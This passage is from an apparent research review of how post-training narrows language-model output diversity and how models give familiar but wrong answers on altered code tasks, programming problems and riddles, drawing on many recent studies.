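Zhang and colleagues present rater bias as one pervasive cause of mode collapse, alongside several that other researchers had already proposed. For one of these, they cite Xiao and colleagues (2024), who showed that training with a KL penalty tends to amplify the answers that most raters prefer. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and that the base model finds the two equally probable. The standard reward model represents this preference as a gap of $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B. This result does not depend on whether A is the more familiar answer.

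The same exponential lets even tiny differences in reward determine which answer the model gives. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low $\beta$. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 produces odds of about 22,000 to 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

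These explanations make different predictions about which answer the trained model will give most often. If raters reward familiarity, it should be the answer the base model already gave most often. If the cause is a majority preference or a chance difference in reward, it could be one the base model rarely gave. Comparing the two models' most common answers is therefore more informative than measuring how much variety was lost.

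Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can also narrow a model's outputs, even before raters compare any answers. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and other features. The stories became more varied with model size for base models and less varied for instruction-tuned ones.

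Released instruction-tuned models have often had preference training as well, so that comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The stronger evidence comes from models that Springer and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. Variety fell as these models fitted the fine-tuning data more closely, and it fell further with more examples. The researchers' explanation is that the data covers a small range of topics, so a model that learns from it how to answer also learns to stay within that range. They then had models write a short description of the topic before each answer, and prevented fine-tuning from changing how the models chose those descriptions. This reduced the loss of variety by up to a factor of six.

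Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the losses stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate versions. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Two of the three lines of models went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning. The third, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

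| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety while learning from reasoning examples written by just two other models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the variety. Preference training later reduced it again. The first loss happened before preference training, so biased preferences can't have caused it directly, though the models that wrote the examples may have lost variety during their own post-training.

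The chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins, may also reduce the variety of answers. Zhang and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025) as finding that rigid templates restrict variety. One plausible reason is that every fine-tuning example contains the same markers, so they become a cue for the style of those examples. Writing out reasoning before the answer does not seem to cause the loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning in the Think models, accuracy on the harder tasks fell, but the variety of answers generally did not recover.

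Models' answers sometimes become less varied just because the models make fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong programs. On mathematics problems, 57–64% remained. But on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the models had settled on the misconception, so taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than using a single answer.

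### Fine-tuning can correct variety in either direction

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the September 2026 study by Skobelev and colleagues, found that models can be too varied as well as too narrow, and that fine-tuning can correct either problem. The outcome depends on how varied the training examples are and how many there are, so the Springer result, in which more data made things worse, doesn't mean that fine-tuning always narrows outputs.

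Skobelev and colleagues write $C(q)$ for the model's chance of repeating an answer and $C(p)$ for that of the people or programs it should resemble. They imagine fitting the model many times on different samples of the data. Let $b(a)$ be the amount by which the fitted models overestimate the probability of token $a$ on average. Then the average gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \text{variance} + \sum_a b(a)^2 + 2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)$$

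The first two terms can't be negative, so they push toward mode collapse. The third is negative when the models underestimate the tokens that are common in the target, and it can outweigh the other two. Limited data can therefore leave a model either too uniform or too varied. For any one model, the absolute value of the gap is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so the gap must close as the model comes to match the target.

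Researchers fine-tuned four small models to answer three opinion surveys as people from particular demographic groups would. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated themselves 1.61 to 2.92 times as often as people did, so they used about one-third to two-thirds as many effective answers. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. The fourth model had started closest to that level, and small amounts of data first made it worse. On one survey, its repetition rate rose to 2.22 times the human rate before falling again.

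In the experiment with programs, fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved the variety of all four models' programs toward the human level, whether it had started too high or too low.

These findings fit with those of Springer and colleagues. Fine-tuning moves a model's variety toward that of its examples, so its answers become less varied if the examples are narrow and more varied if they come from a broad group of people. But matching human variety doesn't ensure correct answers. If 90% of the people in the data share a misconception, a model fine-tuned to match them perfectly will repeat it 90% of the time.

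### Does training on checkable answers correct a wrong prior?

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so $\alpha$ is zero and $\Delta$ is 1. The inequality becomes $\beta \log R > 1$, and with a small $\beta$ the right answer should overcome almost any prior. With $R = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, $\beta \log R$ is about 0.3, so the inequality fails and the right answer wins.

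Real training can fall short of this optimum because the model learns only from answers it happens to produce. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a small group of answers to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, the model learns essentially nothing from that problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that with groups of eight, 43% of groups contain no right answer when its probability is 10%, and 92.3% when its probability is 1%. If the only possible answers are the right one and a wrong one that is 20 times as probable, about 68% of groups contain no right answer.

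When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, training doesn't reward the wrong answer. But training on other problems can still make a rare right answer disappear, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. As training makes the model favor its most likely answers more strongly in general, the model can stop producing the right answer before it has produced it often enough for training to reinforce it.

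Training can also favor common correct solutions over rare correct ones. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that a group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong answers, so the model can learn from it, but not a particular rare correct solution. If half of all answers are correct and the rare solution makes up 5% of all answers, this probability is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. In this example, medium-sized groups carry the highest risk because groups of two are often all right or all wrong, and groups of 32 usually include the rare solution.

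Researchers often measure the effect with pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 rounds through its training problems. Between the fifth round and the last, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that, within the number of attempts allowed, more questions lost a correct solution after training than gained one.

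Training also produced some gains, despite the fall in the total. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a noticeable share became solvable early in training. When they trained only on problems for which the current group of attempts contained no success, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's level. Training on checkable answers can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves as well as narrow it, and the usual recipe trains mostly on problems the model can already solve.

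The lost solutions may still be within the model's ability. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines this in Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training mostly changed the model's choice of opening step, where probabilities shifted 11 to 16 times as much as they did later on. The model could still complete the other solutions once it had started them. Prompting alone didn't bring them back, but changes aimed at the opening step restored up to 38% of the range of solutions without lowering first-attempt accuracy. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a related result for arithmetic, where training changed the probabilities of final outputs but not the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

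Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, come closest to testing whether such training overturns a wrong favourite. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model to give either the correct answer or whichever answer was most frequent in the group. Rewarding the most frequent answer overturned some wrong favourites, though it might be expected to reinforce them all. Of 66 hard problems on which the base model's most frequent answer was wrong, 13 had a correct favourite after 20 training steps, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. None of the 66 was deliberately included in the training. On a larger set of 500 problems, the share with a correct favourite rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with this method and to 84.5% when correct answers were rewarded.

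Rewarding a wrong answer did so little harm because training on a problem accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from other problems in the batch, and the mistaken rewards pushed training in unrelated directions, so they largely cancelled out. Wilson and colleagues checked this explanation by corrupting 20% of the correct rewards. Random corruption left the average direction of training unchanged. When they chose which rewards to corrupt by a shared rule based on answer length, the cosine between the corrupted and correct directions fell to 0.29 (1 means the directions are the same).

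A preference for familiar text is a shared rule of this kind because it favours the same sort of answer on every prompt, so more data from the same raters will not average it out. The harm may still be small in some subjects. On mathematics problems, an ordinary reward model gave a cosine of 0.98, only slightly below the ideal. But those problems were not chosen to make the familiar answer wrong, so the cosine could be much lower for altered riddles.

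## Recognising the error in code

Typicality errors are easier to study in code than in most text, because running a program usually shows whether it is right. Jones and Steinhardt ran the earliest direct test, on Codex.

### Swapping the order of operations

Some functions use one operation on single numbers, such as squaring, and another to combine two numbers, such as adding. Jones and Steinhardt guessed that programmers usually apply the single-number operation first. Computing a distance or a variance, for example, means adding up squares, while squaring a sum is rarer. They paired four single-number operations (square, cube, quadruple and square root) with three ways of combining numbers (sum, difference and product), and asked Codex to write functions for all 12 pairs in both orders.

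Codex got six out of 12 right (50%) in the usual order and two out of 12 (17%) in the rarer one. Among the pairs where reversing the order led to an error, 75% of the programs were the solution for the usual order. That probably means three programs out of four or six out of eight, because 75% of all ten errors in the rarer order isn't a whole number.

In one case the prompt asked for a function that squares the sum of its inputs. Codex named the function `square_sum`, which fits the request, but the code squared each input and then added the squares. For 3 and 4 the right answer is 49, and this function returns 25. Because

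$$(x+y)^2 = x^2 + y^2 + 2xy$$

the two versions agree whenever either input is zero. A test that used 0 and 5 would pass the wrong program.

The name may have contributed to the mistake, since `square_sum` could just as well describe a function that adds squares. In another experiment, Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for simple functions with misleading names, such as one called `product_plus_2` that should add its inputs. Accuracy fell from 100% to under 5%, and 52–80% of the programs did what the name described.

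Twelve pairs is a very small sample, and with non-negative inputs, swapping the order produces a wrong result in only seven of them. In the other five, the order makes no difference. For example, quadrupling a sum is the same as adding two quadrupled numbers, and squaring a product is the same as multiplying two squares. Jones and Steinhardt also assumed, plausibly but without counting, that the usual order is more frequent on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code.

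A control experiment tested whether the prompt's wording caused the errors. Code on GitHub rarely begins with "Write a function that...", so the new prompts gave the function's name and inputs first, followed by a comment describing it. Overall accuracy was higher, at 54.1%, and swaps toward the usual order made up only 27.2% of the errors. Those percentages fit 13 right answers out of 24 and three swaps among 11 errors.

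All three swaps went from the rarer order to the usual one. This is the most useful detail in the control, because a model that merely mixed up the two orders should make swaps in both directions. But three swaps would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The experiment illustrates the error well but is weak evidence of how often it happens.

### When the bug was in the training data

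Measuring exposure, rather than assuming it, requires models with public training data. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, used five small models trained at least partly on The Stack v2, a public 68-terabyte collection of code. They searched the collection for both the buggy and the later fixed versions of 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects.

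Their search tool stores a compact fingerprint of 50-character stretches, taken at every fiftieth character of each file. Any query of 99 characters must contain one complete stretch if the same text is in the collection. Most single statements are shorter than that, so the researchers padded them with the code on either side. The search divided the pairs into four groups:

| Found in the training data | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
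|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |

A commit is a saved change to a project, so the last column is a rough measure of how long each bug survived.

The researchers gave each model the code that came before the statement and sampled five continuations. In every group, the models reproduced the exact bug more often than the exact fix. They did so most when only the bug was in the training data. Training data that contained only the fix helped the StarCoder2 models a little and SmolLM3 hardly at all.

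However, the models seemed to favour the fix by one measure, which compares the probability of the least probable token in each version. The fix's least probable token was more probable than the buggy version's in 68–79% of pairs, whichever versions had been in the training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the models have learned that the fix is better, but that sampling can still produce the bug.

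If that were right, it would be strong evidence for typicality errors, since the models would have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. But the lowest token probability is a poor guide to what a model will write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three tokens of a bug have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, and that the three tokens of its fix each have a probability of 0.3. The fix scores higher, because its lowest probability is 0.3 and the bug's is 0.05. But multiplying the probabilities gives 0.041 for the bug and 0.027 for the fix, so the model writes the bug 1.5 times as often as the fix.

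Scores that take every token into account were much closer to an even split between bugs and fixes. For the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model, the geometric mean of the token probabilities was higher for the fix in 62% of pairs when only the fix had been in the training data, and in 44% when only the bug had. The geometric mean leaves out the effect of length, but each extra token lowers the chance of writing a line exactly, and the fixes tended to be longer than the bugs. So the models could produce more bugs than fixes without any hidden knowledge of which version is correct.

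The lowest-token score also behaves strangely for a measure of what a model has learned. Training on the fix should have made the score favour it more often, but it favoured the fix in just 68–72% of pairs when only the fix had been in the training data, compared with 77–79% when only the bug had.

In two-thirds of the pairs, neither version was found in The Stack v2, so memorisation of the specific line is unlikely to explain most of the generated bugs. A simpler explanation is that the preceding code came from the buggy file. Each bug is what a programmer wrote after that exact code, and often nothing before it would reveal the mistake. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that the preceding lines may allow several valid continuations.

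The higher rate for bugs found in the training data is better evidence that exposure matters, but there is another possible explanation. These bugs survived about three times as many commits as bugs for which neither version was found. A mistake that goes unnoticed for so long may look natural, and a model might write it whether or not it had seen that copy. The search is also imprecise for short statements, because most of the matching text can be surrounding code.

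Whether the models favoured the bug or the fix depended heavily on the kind of bug. When the fix changed a number, the preference could reverse depending on which version had been in the training data. For the model Mellum-4B, the geometric mean favoured the fix in 87 pairs and the bug in 31 when only the fix had been in the training data. When only the bug had been there, it favoured the bug in 102 pairs and the fix in 56. When the fix changed an operator that compares or combines two values, all the models favoured the fix regardless of exposure. When the fix involved a unary operator, such as the exclamation mark that means "not" in Java, they favoured the bug even if only the fix had been in the training data. That category had few pairs, with 18 favouring the bug and 5 the fix in Mellum-4B.

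Training a model on known data is a cleaner way to study memorisation. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) describes fine-tuning six code models on projects created after the models' release. The models memorised frequent, predictable snippets most, and larger models memorised more. The first result supports the link between frequency and recall, although the experiment didn't test whether recall led to wrong programs.

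### Copying a bug from memory or from the page

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 real Java bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection, and had seven models continue each file from the line before the bug. They didn't have the models' training data, so they looked for exact copies of the historical bug or its fix. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the exact bug 152 times and the exact fix 151 times.

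Guo and colleagues also counted a completion as buggy if it resembled the bug more than the fix. By that count, 83% of GPT-4o's buggy lines were exact copies of the historical bug, compared with 15% to 51% for the other six models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model they tested separately, reproduced 65 bugs and 76 fixes exactly, so reasoning before answering didn't remove the problem.

An exact copy doesn't prove that the model memorised the file. In one of the bugs, a programmer creates two iterators (objects that step through a shape's outline) but takes the second from the shape `p1` instead of `p2`. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have memorised the line, or it may have repeated the pattern from the first iterator, as the programmer probably did.

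Models can copy nearby code even when it has nothing to do with the task. Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated function before ordinary programming problems. Its body was a single useless line, such as `pass`, which does nothing in Python. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line, and 62–93% of its answers contained that line. The wrong answers came from the prompt, so they may not have depended on how common the line was in training. Removing the nearby code is a quick way to check for copying.

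Guo and colleagues' results on newer bugs make memorisation a more likely explanation for GPT-4o. They repeated the test on ConDefects, a collection of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen. Exact copies made up 21% of GPT-4o's buggy lines, down from 83% on Defects4J. For Google's Gemma-7B, the share was 15% on the old bugs and 19% on the new ones. One would expect this pattern if GPT-4o had memorised much of Defects4J and Gemma hadn't. The comparison is rough, because the two collections contain different kinds of code.

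### Solving a more famous problem

A model can also write correct code for the wrong problem. LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, has a famous problem that asks for the single median of two sorted arrays combined. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of five models on a similar-looking problem, which asks for "the medians of the two arrays" and never calls the arrays sorted. All five models returned code for the LeetCode problem.

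Suppose the arrays are [9, 1, 5] and [2, 8, 4]. The altered problem has two answers, 5 and 4. The famous problem has one answer, 4.5, for the same six numbers. The altered problem is also easier, since it needs only a sort of each array while the famous one requires a clever algorithm, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the mistake.

The prompt was poor, however. It kept the original's variable names and limits, and one sentence broke off after "the overall run time complexity should be". A reader who knew the original might reasonably take the prompt for a damaged copy and repair it. The test also used only this one handmade prompt, so it shows that five models can all make this error on the same prompt, but not how often the error occurs.

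A second altered problem helps show when the error occurs. It described an array made by joining two sorted arrays and asked which of the two had more elements. All five models solved it when the text was clean. After Sendyka and colleagues garbled the text, none identified the real question. Three wrote programs to find the median of two sorted arrays, and two wrote unrelated programs. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a model relies more on its prior when its reading of the prompt is weak.

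The researchers tested the effect of noise more widely on 20 old LeetCode problems and 20 published in March 2025, after the models' release. They added typing errors to the problem statements, deleted words or cut off the end. At the three highest levels of damage, the models solved the old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and the new ones in none. All five models solved an old problem from little more than "Given a signed 32-bit integ", the start of an exercise on reversing a number's digits.

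The new problems were harder, so the zero partly reflects difficulty. But the models can't have worked out the rest of a problem from half a sentence. They recognised the old exercises and gave the familiar answer, which happened to be right. The same habit produces wrong answers on new problems that resemble famous ones.

Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, looked for such mistakes among ordinary benchmark tasks. They gave 865 programming tasks to six models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and examined the 114 that every model failed. In 45 of these they found "wrong problem mapping", in which a model treats a task as the wrong class of problem. A task could show more than one kind of mistake.

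One task gives a string of square brackets and asks whether some of them, kept in order, form a valid sequence with one pair inside another. All six models adapted the standard method for checking that brackets balance. The program stores each opening bracket, removes one when it meets a closing bracket, and returns "true" as soon as it detects nesting. It can wrongly return "true" for `[[]`, because the inner pair closes while the outer bracket is still stored, even though the outer bracket never closes.

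This example fits the definition of a typicality error less closely than the two medians do. The programs used a familiar method, but they didn't correctly solve the usual bracket problem. Sharifloo and colleagues also sorted the failures after seeing them, without first predicting which familiar problem each task would evoke.

Some of the 45 cases probably reflect a lack of ability. Twenty came from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems on which models failed more often when the correct solution was longer and more complicated. A model that can't find the right algorithm may use one it has seen instead. Another 24 came from the hard part of BigCodeBench, where many prompts left out details that the tests required, so some failures came from reasonable readings of an unclear request.

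Stronger models can be more prone to one version of this problem. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than Meta's Llama 3.3 on three of the four benchmarks but slightly worse on the hard BigCodeBench tasks, where it failed 109 of 148 and Llama failed 101. One task was to write a program that goes through every address in a network range. Llama's program included them all, but Claude's skipped the two addresses that networks conventionally reserve. Claude's version would often be better in practice, and it is an error only if the person asking literally meant every address.

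### Default libraries and outdated interfaces

Programmers often leave the choice of tools to the model, and models tend to pick popular ones. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. The reference solutions for 305 of the tasks didn't use NumPy, the standard library for numerical work, but the models used it for 192 of those tasks.

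A reference solution is only one way to solve a task, and the prompt told the models to use some external library, so many of those choices may have been good. Other wordings of the prompt produced similar preferences. For new projects, the researchers described software poorly suited to Python, including a trading platform that must respond with very little delay. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for fast programs that handle memory safely.

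Twist and colleagues then asked the same models to rank the best tools for each project. The rankings only weakly predicted the tools the models had used. A model can therefore recommend one language and write in another, which suggests that ignorance of the alternatives doesn't fully explain the choice. If the request leaves the choice open, a popular default is at worst a poor decision. It becomes a typicality error when the request rules it out, for instance by naming another library or setting a speed that Python can't reach.

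Outdated interfaces are easier to judge because the specification defines what the code should call. An interface, or API, is the set of functions a library offers and the inputs they accept. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries released after the training data of the 11 models they tested ended. One change removed `scipy.histogram` in favour of `numpy.histogram`. The researchers described each change in the prompt, asked for a program that used the new version, and ran the result with the matching release of the library.

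| Information in the prompt | Programs that used at least part of the change | Share of those programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

Multiplying the columns shows that roughly 32% of all programs both used the change and ran when the model had only the description, and roughly 62% did when it also had the documentation. One model, CodeLlama-13B, used the recommended replacement for a removed function in 16% of cases with the description alone and 89% with the documentation.

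Much of the problem was therefore missing information. When a library adds a new function, the model has no old version to default to, and without documentation it has to guess the inputs. A better test of bias is a function that keeps its name but takes different inputs, because the familiar call still looks right. These changes were the hardest even with full documentation. The models used them in 87% of programs, and 58% of those programs ran.

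Ashik and colleagues also sorted the failures that remained after they told the models to reason first and then check their own code. Of the 976 programs that failed, 195 did not adopt the change at all. Only 16% of these, about 32 programs, relied solely on the old interface. Another 42% left out what the change required, and some of these may also reflect old habits. The other 781 programs adopted the change but failed to run, most often because of wrong inputs. Clear use of the old interface thus accounted for about 3% of all failures, so not every broken call can be blamed on a habit of writing older code.

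The study deliberately used models whose training data ended before December 2023, and the models wrote each program without running it. A current coding agent that runs its code gets an error as soon as it calls a removed function, and can correct the call. Old functions that still work are more likely to stay in the code, because the program runs and may produce no more than a warning.

### What to look for in a review

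Code with a typicality error usually looks finished. It runs, its style is conventional, and its name and comments may repeat the request correctly, as those of `square_sum` did, so reading the description at the top is a poor check. It's better to find the line of code that carries out each unusual detail of the request. If the program would be the same without that detail in the request, the model has probably ignored it.

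Another sign is an assumption that isn't in the request. Code that relies on sorted arrays when the request doesn't mention sorting is probably a solution to a different problem. The same is true of code that returns one value when the user asked for two, or that omits cases the user included.

Tests should use inputs on which the requested program and its common relative give different results:

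| Request | Likely substitute | A check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Square the sum of two numbers | Add their squares | Inputs 3 and 4 should give 49, not 25 |
| Find the median of each of two unsorted arrays | Find one median of two sorted arrays | [9, 1, 5] and [2, 8, 4] should give 5 and 4 |
| Detect a closed pair of brackets inside another | Stop at the first sign of nesting | `[[]` should give "false" |
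| List every address in a network range | Skip the two reserved addresses | A range of four addresses should give four results, not two |
| Call `numpy.histogram` | Call `scipy.histogram` | Search the code for the old name |

Ordinary examples often fail to distinguish the correct program from the common one. A program that swaps the square and the sum still passes when the inputs are all zeros, and one that wrongly assumes sorted input passes when the array is already sorted. Tests written by the same model are especially suspect because they may contain the same misreading as the program.

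Constants, negations and the inputs of recently changed functions are worth checking one by one, because they are easy to overlook and the results on Java bugs and library updates suggest that models often get them wrong. When a model continues existing code, a reviewer should also compare the new line with the lines just above it, since the model may have copied a variable such as `p1` from them.

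Some wrong programs are simpler than the one requested without being more common. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for code that would delete only the files that imported every package on a list. When the list had at least three packages, Codex wrote code that wrongly deleted files for at least 80% of the prompts, often because the code checked for any one package, or only the first. Codex was right 90% of the time with one or two packages, so the length of the list is a better explanation for the error than imitation of a well-known program that deletes too much. Shortening the list would help with this error, but it would do little for a model that had solved a well-known exercise instead of the task it was given.

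## Recognising the error in altered riddles and puzzles

Researchers can't test a prose answer by running it, as they can with code. Instead, they take a famous problem, change a few words so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes too. The two versions form a minimal pair, meaning two inputs that differ by one small edit that changes the correct answer.

Good altered problems are hard to write. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) set three rules for the people who wrote their pairs of original and altered problems. The altered problem had to need a different method, because models cope well with new numbers when the method stays the same. It also had to have only one reasonable answer, and its wording had to stay as close as possible to the original. In one pair, two cars leave cities 300 km apart, and the model has to work out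 when they meet. The cars drive toward each other in the original, but in the altered version they drive away from each other and never meet.

### Thirty pairs of riddles

For the riddle experiment described earlier, Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote a version of each with the trick removed. They put all 60 versions to nine models ten times each, for 5,400 replies in total. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model marked each reply as right or wrong and labelled its reasoning "inventive" if it used a trick or "literal" if it took the question at face value. A person independently marked 240 of the replies and agreed closely with that model's marking.

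The last column of the table comes from a separate test of whether the models had memorised the genuine riddles.

| Model | Right on genuine riddles | Right on altered riddles | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
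| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, and the overall average fell from 84.9% to 50.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the genuine riddles and the worst on the altered ones.

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models used a trick that the question didn't need. But the "inventive" label covers any trick, including a new pun, so the share of errors that repeated the original riddle's answer could be lower. The models also responded to the edits some of the time, using a trick in 49.7% of their replies to altered riddles, compared with 82.7% for genuine ones.

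One hundred adults showed the opposite pattern. Each wrote answers to three genuine and three altered riddles, with no time limit. They got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right, and gave a trick answer to only 11.6% of the altered ones. Taking the riddle literally accounted for 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. The researchers dropped eight answers from people who already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorised. Each person also saw both kinds of riddle in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, while the models received each riddle on its own. Still, the human scores show that people can find an answer to most of the altered riddles.

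Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the nine models ran in thinking mode, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose accuracy fell least, may have reasoned before it answered. The researchers left every model except Qwen on its default settings. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3 models think by default, at the "high" level, and 3.1 Pro doesn't support the "minimal" setting. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average accuracy on the altered riddles is about 46%.

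### Memory that helps and hurts

To measure recall, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words in a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. A shorter opening often doesn't identify the riddle, and a longer one leaves little to complete except a stock question such as "How is that possible?" They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word. All nine models completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo, but there were other riddles that no model completed.

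The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the genuine riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each, that increase would raise its chance to about 59% on the genuine riddle and lower it to about 43% on the altered one.

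These effects are modest, but their opposite directions fit a model that retrieves the old answer and gives it whether or not it applies. If some riddles were just easier to understand than others, accuracy should rise or fall together on both versions. The result is still only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which riddles the models had seen. For example, famous riddles may have wording that suggests a trick more strongly, which would make their altered versions harder for another reason.

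A model that remembers a riddle doesn't always repeat its answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recalled 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but Gemini got 86.0% of the altered riddles right and Claude got 34.6%.

### Good and bad items

Some of the 30 pairs are much better than others. In one of the best, six people each take one of the six eggs in a basket, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg. The old explanation would now leave two eggs in the basket, so it gives the wrong number however the puzzle is read.

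A pair about spelling is much weaker. The original is a sentence that mentions a railroad crossing, followed by the question "Can you spell that without any R's?" The answer is T-H-A-T, because "that" refers to the word itself. The altered version changes "R's" to "T's", and the official answer is no, because the word "that" contains a T. This supposedly literal answer relies on the original trick. The answer is also no if "that" means the whole sentence, which includes "out" and "the", so we can't tell from a model's answer which reading it used.

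The researchers classed the answers to five of the genuine riddles as literal, such as a kitten for something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't one. Those five pairs of genuine and altered riddles therefore don't contrast a trick with a plain reading. Several altered riddles also keep the question "How is that possible?" when nothing needs explaining. Someone told that ten peaches minus three leaves seven, then asked how that is possible, might reasonably look for a catch.

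These flaws may widen the gap between the genuine and altered riddles. They are unlikely to explain most of it, since people got 80.5% of the same altered riddles right.

### How the reasoning goes wrong

A one-sentence explanation reveals little about how a model reached its answer. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues examined longer reasoning in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025). They wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles and tested 11 models. The best models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but on the variants the six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (o3). The researchers use "phantom recall" to mean confidently repeating a memorised solution that no longer fits.

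To catalogue the errors, they took 50 chains of reasoning from five small open models and treated each sentence as a step. They then separated what the step took as given, its premise, from what it concluded:

| Premise | Conclusion | Name of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Logically sound step |
| Right | Wrong | Deductive failure |
| Wrong | Wrong | Compounded failure |
| Wrong | Right | Fortuitous correctness |

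A fifth category covers sentences that only restate a clue. A premise can be faulty because it distorts a clue, rests on too little evidence, assumes something not stated in the puzzle, builds on an earlier mistake or is wrongly inferred from earlier information. A conclusion can be faulty because its premise is faulty, because the model failed to rule out an option, or because of some other fallacy.

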